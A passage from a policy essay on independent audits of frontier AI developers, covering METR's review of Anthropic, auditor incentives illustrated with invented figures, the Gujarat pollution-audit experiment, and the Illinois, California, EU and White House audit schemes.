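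Suppose Alder has 10,000 records of odd behaviour by Heron, 10 of which reveal a serious problem. A team with time to read 600 records chosen at random has about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. A team three times as large, reading 1,800, would have about an 86% chance. A good assessor does better than random selection because she knows where to look, and Alder's staff could point her to the worst cases if they wanted to.

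Assessors can also use AI to read material they can't read themselves. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A review that finds no problems is therefore less reassuring than the amount of material covered might suggest.

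METR may be able to grow, since by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, some of it for risk assessments and incident investigations. Hiring is probably a bigger limit than funding, because METR needs people who understand frontier training well enough to question those who do it, and developers compete for the same people.

### Personal ties and access that a developer can withdraw

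METR and Anthropic also belong to a small professional world. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. He later co-wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed. These connections don't show that anyone influenced METR's conclusions, but a bank examiner with similar ones would normally have to disclose them and might have to step aside.

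Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. An assessor that wants to keep its access so that it can help prevent something worse later has a reason to soften a criticism or keep a dispute private, and readers would have no way of knowing if METR had done so.

METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. In May it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November it reported that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public. That timing suggests that pleasing Anthropic was not METR's main concern. METR also takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

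But readers have to infer METR's independence from its behaviour, and would have to do the same for every new assessor. Formal protections would help, such as a fixed term that the developer can't cut short, or a requirement that the developer publish its reason for ending the arrangement early. METR asked for some protections the day before Anthropic's announcement, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, so METR's negotiations with Anthropic seem to have achieved something.

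### Whether a review can certify a threshold or stop a release

None of these reviews certifies that a developer has met a numerical threshold. METR used the word "plausible" in its opinion on Anthropic's factor of 2, which is sensible given how uncertain the evidence is. A certifier would have needed a fixed metric and a rule for borderline results, and Anthropic's threshold has neither. METR has also said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits and that it didn't mean to claim otherwise.

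None of the announced terms let a reviewer stop a release. A reviewer can publish its opinion, which may embarrass a developer into waiting, but METR's reviews have generally come too late for that. METR published its opinion of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the opinion covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models. If Anthropic really was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would have made in about seven months at its earlier pace.

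Embedding should shorten the delay, because METR's staff no longer have to wait for a risk report before they start. By the end of November, METR's list of publications had no report labelled as the embedded team's work. McCandlish said the November assessment began well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. OpenAI's assessors had only just started, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March 2027.

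According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report. METR and SecureBio reviewed parts of the August report, but by arrangement with Anthropic, whose claims they were checking.

Later in November, Anthropic moved closer to METR's view. According to Rodriguez, the company stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, citing the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report. This doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic was preparing its own analysis and since August had privately described a factor above 2 as plausible.

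Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically require Anthropic to pause, because its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. By the time it crossed the threshold, Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protection against theft and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

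## Who should choose, pay and authorise the certifier

METR works at Anthropic by invitation and takes no fee. If the law requires outside checks, many certifiers will probably be businesses that depend on fees, often paid by the developers they judge. Accountants, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked under this arrangement, so there is evidence on how it goes wrong and what helps.

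### When an auditor gains from a false pass

Suppose an audit firm called Cedar finds that Alder's filter lets through too many harmful requests. If Cedar reports this, Alder will hire somebody else next year. Cedar gains from passing the filter anyway if:

value of the future business it protects > chance of detection × loss if caught

Say that Alder's future business is worth $4 million in profit to Cedar. There is a 5% chance that somebody discovers a false pass, which would cost Cedar $20 million in penalties and lost clients. The expected loss is $1 million, so Cedar comes out $3 million ahead by passing the filter. Reforms change different parts of this calculation (all the figures are invented):

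| Arrangement | Business protected | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder chooses and pays Cedar | $4m | 5% | $20m | $1m | Yes |
| A central fund pays, but Alder still chooses | $4m | 5% | $20m | $1m | Yes |
| A public body assigns auditors at random, but Alder still pays | $1.5m | 5% | $20m | $1m | Yes |
| Random assignment and central payment together | $0.5m | 5% | $20m | $1m | No |
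| Alder chooses and pays, but a second team repeats a quarter of the tests | $4m | 25% | $20m | $5m | No |
| Alder chooses and pays, but Cedar faces much heavier liability | $4m | 5% | $100m | $5m | No |

Paying auditors centrally does little by itself, because a developer can still drop an auditor it dislikes. Assigning auditors at random removes that power, but if the developer pays, it can still haggle over the fee or offer a bonus. Even with both reforms, the auditor may hope to sell the developer other services, so it could still lose business by displeasing the developer.

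A court can't collect $100 million from Cedar if Cedar has assets of only $10 million, so a law that relies on liability would also have to require insurance. If only false passes carried heavy penalties, Cedar might fail good filters.

Repeat checks work only if the second team can show that the auditor, Cedar, was wrong. It often can if the developer, Alder, committed to a limit of 1 in 100. If Alder promised only "appropriate" safeguards, Cedar can defend almost any verdict, and the chance of detecting a wrong one falls to nearly zero. A vague threshold therefore makes the auditor less reliable as well as the developer.

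The pressure on Cedar also grows with the consequences of its verdict. If a failed audit forces Alder to wait ten weeks at a cost of $200 million, Alder has reason to offer far more than $4 million of future business. A law that gives auditors power over releases therefore needs to protect their independence more strongly than one that only has them give an opinion.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

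Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

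In two regions, the experiment covered all 473 plants that had to commission audits from private firms. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
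| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

At the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. These showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

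The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the scheme. Some misreporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit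 rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit.

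The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Two years is also too short to tell whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude. A tentative estimate puts the cost of the new rules at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

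### What carries over to AI developers

The Gujarat experiment shows that rules on paper don't make auditors honest when the client can replace them. The state already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence. Most proposals for AI auditing include some of these features, and the results suggest they aren't enough.

Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. If only four organisations are qualified to audit Alder, Cedar has a 1 in 4 chance of getting Alder again next year even if a public body draws lots. That body would also have to exclude auditors with personal or financial ties to Alder, which might leave only one or two candidates. But the public body would still choose the auditor, so Cedar couldn't win Alder's business by being lenient.

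Yearly rotation would also waste a lot of work. A pollution auditor spent about a day at a plant on each of three visits a year, whereas METR needed about 11 weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A public body could assign Cedar to Alder for three years, and neither side could end the arrangement early.

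Repeat checks would work well for some AI tests and badly for others. In Gujarat, the second team usually measured the same pollutants at the same outlets within two weeks. Similarly, a second team could send 3,000 new harmful requests to the same version of Heron's filter and compare the failure rates. It would be much harder to check whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, because careful, honest experts can disagree about it. So a numerical threshold also makes the auditor easier to check. With only five developers, repeating 20% of audits would mean repeating one a year, so it would be better to repeat 20% of the tests in every audit.

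A small market may have an advantage, because a damaged reputation could hurt an auditor more when it has few potential clients. Duflo and colleagues mention this argument but doubt that reputation is enough, since even very concentrated American audit and rating markets have produced unreliable reports. An AI auditor's mistakes may also stay hidden for years if nobody misuses the model.

The other factor was a regulator that acted on what it learned. If auditors accurately report that Alder has broken its limit and nobody acts, Alder has little reason to fix the filter, just as the plants slightly over their limit had little reason to clean up.

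### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which an issuer can approach several agencies and buy only the most favourable rating. In this model, competition between agencies can make matters worse because it gives issuers more opportunities to shop around. A study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

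More AI auditors would therefore not solve the problem if a developer such as Alder could privately approach several and publish only the most favourable verdict, just as it could with repeated filter tests. To prevent this, a developer should have to name every auditor it engages and publish every verdict.

A regulator that relies on a company for expertise can miss safety problems, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not know. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had failed to pass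 on important safety information.

A regulator can delegate tests, but it needs enough skill and access to repeat some of them. Otherwise, it will struggle to tell a good certificate from a bad one.

### Four candidates for certifier

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the developer | Weak, because it wants repeat business | Often strong on company controls, less so on AI models | Whatever the contract allows | Its published opinion, if the contract lets it publish |
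| Nonprofit assessor | Better if it refuses fees, but it needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access | High, but with few staff | By invitation | Publicity |
| Government institute | No need for fees, but exposed to politics | High in some areas, such as cybersecurity | Mostly voluntary, though a law could require it | None over releases at present |
| Licensed private body | Depends on who assigns and pays it | A regulator can set a minimum | A law can guarantee it | Whatever the law attaches to its certificate |

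Government institutes have some advantages. The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't depend on developers for income, and both have tested frontier models before release. They can also work with intelligence agencies. That matters because the right limit for Alder's filter depends on how many groups are planning attacks, which Alder and Cedar can't easily find out.

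But neither institute is set up as a certifier. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the aim of the institute's evaluations would not be to declare any AI system safe. Both largely depend on developers agreeing to be tested. An institute that helps Alder repair its filter and then certifies the repair would also be judging its own work.

Political pressure may be a bigger problem than money. A government may want its own developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, or may dislike regulation. President Trump said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An institute whose budget and leadership depend on such a president could find it hard to fail a major American model.

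Licensed private bodies could provide more staff than a government institute. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft federal law, would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would retain for audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). With a licence to lose, Cedar would face a larger loss if caught, and government oversight might make detection more likely. But if Alder still picks from the licensed bodies, each has a reason to be the most accommodating, as Gujarat's auditors did even though they were licensed.

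These candidates can share the work. A licensed body could carry out the audit and a government institute could repeat some of the tests, while nonprofits look for dangers that neither has thought of.

### The schemes now adopted

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Who accredits | What follows a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | Nobody | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state may sue over the breach |
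| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Normally whoever commissions the audit | The state | Neither law makes an audit compulsory |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Normally the developer | Nobody, though the Code describes suitable evaluators | The developer must take the findings into account, and the Commission can act under the AI Act |
| White House accord | The developer | Normally the developer | Nobody | A committee of the developer's board should see that the problem is fixed |

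In all four, the developer selects its own assessor. None of them uses random assignment, central payment or routine repeat checks.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of these schemes that legally requires regular audits. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 2028, companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models above California's computing threshold will need an audit every year.

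The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains several useful protections. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

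Suppose Alder hires Cedar for its first audit in 2028. Cedar must mainly judge whether Alder has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following its own framework. If the filter lets through 30 of 1,000 requests against a limit of 10, Cedar should report a material deviation. If it lets through 11, Cedar might reasonably call that substantial compliance. If Alder's framework had set the limit at 100, Cedar would have to accept that either result met it, however dangerous that might be.

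Alder then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, and even if it asks for more, the Act lets Alder black out trade secrets and some other sensitive material. Alder must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. But Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence on commercial and safety grounds, and an Illinois regulator could receive a report with similar gaps.

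The Act has no separate penalty for an unfavourable audit. The Attorney General can sue Alder for breaking its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to a company that has no audit. If a thorough audit cost $6 million, Alder could save money by skipping it the first time, though the bad publicity might cost more than Alder saved.

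The ban on payment by results removes the crudest bribe Alder could offer Cedar, but Alder can still drop Cedar after a year. Publication makes Cedar somewhat more likely to be caught. What Cedar would lose if caught is uncertain, because the Illinois General Assembly named no body that could take away Cedar's right to audit.

The Act may still influence a future federal scheme. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime as a substitute only if it also requires independent audits. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor probably wouldn't qualify.

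#### California and the EU

California has started with the auditors instead of the developers. AB 1405 creates a compulsory state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for verifiers. A credential gives an auditor something to lose, and Illinois has no equivalent. But a Californian developer that expects a bad verdict can decide not to commission an audit. Each state has adopted half of a workable system. A developer active in both could choose an auditor with a Californian credential for its Illinois audit, though Illinois doesn't require this.

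Under the EU Code, signatories appoint independent external evaluators to test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may be more likely to qualify for it if it offers evaluators poor access or too little time.

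Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. If the Commission did this regularly, at least for a sample of models, signatories and the evaluators they choose would have to expect a second evaluation.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring for their models, an internal team that checks whether these work, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

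Much depends on the outside assessor, but according to the National Law Review, the accord sets no rules on the assessor's qualifications, independence, testing methods or publication. The accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is "auditor or evaluator", so a company could presumably comply by commissioning tests of its controls without a full audit. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it.

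On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA (2026):

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

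The deadline for hiring the auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would apply. An auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, but the company will both write them and be the auditor's client. CNA reports no date for a first audit report.

The board committee is the accord's most promising feature. If Cedar reports a failed filter only to the executives who want to release Heron, those executives can ignore it. Independent directors have a smaller personal stake in the launch and a duty to oversee management. Still, they answer to the company's shareholders, who would bear the cost of a delay.

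The accord may become firmer, since its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. That puts the report around 1 February 2027, just after the companies' own deadline.

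### Dividing the certifier's work

The evidence from Gujarat suggests an arrangement in which no single party controls the result:

1. A public body licenses auditors, checks them for conflicts of interest and assigns them to developers for fixed terms.
2. Developers pay a levy into a central fund, which pays auditors enough to do the work properly.
3. A government institute or a second auditor repeats a random sample of the tests.
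4. The auditor reports its findings to the regulator and the developer's board, and publishes as much as security allows.
5. The regulator, not the auditor, decides on penalties and whether to restrict a model.

Because of the last point, Cedar can concentrate on whether the filter meets its limit, without weighing a $200 million delay against the danger. Alder would still have a motive to influence Cedar, but few ways to reward it.

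The cost would be small for companies of this size. If each audit took 12 people working for a year at $500,000 each, six developers would pay $36 million between them. The $6 million share would be about 80 minutes of revenue for the developer considered earlier, which has $40 billion in annual revenue. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because SB 315 makes large developers share the cost of administering the Act. Lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

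However, this arrangement gives a great deal of power to the public body, which developers could lobby and politicians could fill with allies. Assigned auditors may also know less about a company than those it would have chosen. Gujarat's pollution auditors all did broadly the same job, but a biosecurity expert and a specialist in AI deception can't replace each other. The public body would probably need a separate list of auditors for each kind of risk, and some lists would be very short.

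### Arguments for waiting

The most common objection to compulsory audits is that nobody has agreed on what auditors should check. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned Illinois lawmakers that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards were written for other kinds of audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that AI audits involve complex judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work.

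This is a good reason not to let an auditor certify that a model is "safe", but a weaker reason to delay audits of specific claims. Cedar doesn't need an agreed theory of catastrophic risk to check whether 30 requests in 1,000 got through a filter, or whether Alder's executives saw the result. Under the accord, the companies themselves will meet to develop standards and best practices, so if compulsory audits wait for accepted standards, those standards might be the ones that suit the companies.

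Auditors are also scarce. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added requirements for competence and experience, and Curran joined the bill's sponsors. Nobody accredits the auditors, so the developer still has to judge whether they meet those requirements.

Supporters of early audits reply that few firms will train people for work that no law requires. Illinois gives these firms about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, and only a handful of companies will need an audit. But when the government in Gujarat demanded reports without checking their quality, plants bought the cheapest paperwork that satisfied the rule, and the regulator learned so little from it that reviewing it became a formality. If there aren't enough good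 auditors by 2028, a few thorough audits would be more useful than a shallow one for every company.

Security is a more serious concern, as the attacks on METR showed. SB 315 lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on site. These restrictions make theft harder, but they also make it harder for a second team to retrace Cedar's work. The developer could keep Cedar's complete notes in a sealed archive on its own premises, with hashes held elsewhere, and open it only for the second team.

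Companies also worry that a candid audit will be used against them. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. As with incident reports, a company would have less reason to hide problems from its auditor if penalties were lower for those it disclosed and fixed promptly.

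According to DLA Piper, a Virginia law passed this year tells officials to first assess whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have. Such a study will be more useful if it includes some real audits. The six companies that signed the accord are about to hire auditors anyway, and a government institute could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests in 2027. Six companies are too few for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but the repeat tests would at least show how often auditors chosen by developers get the answer wrong.
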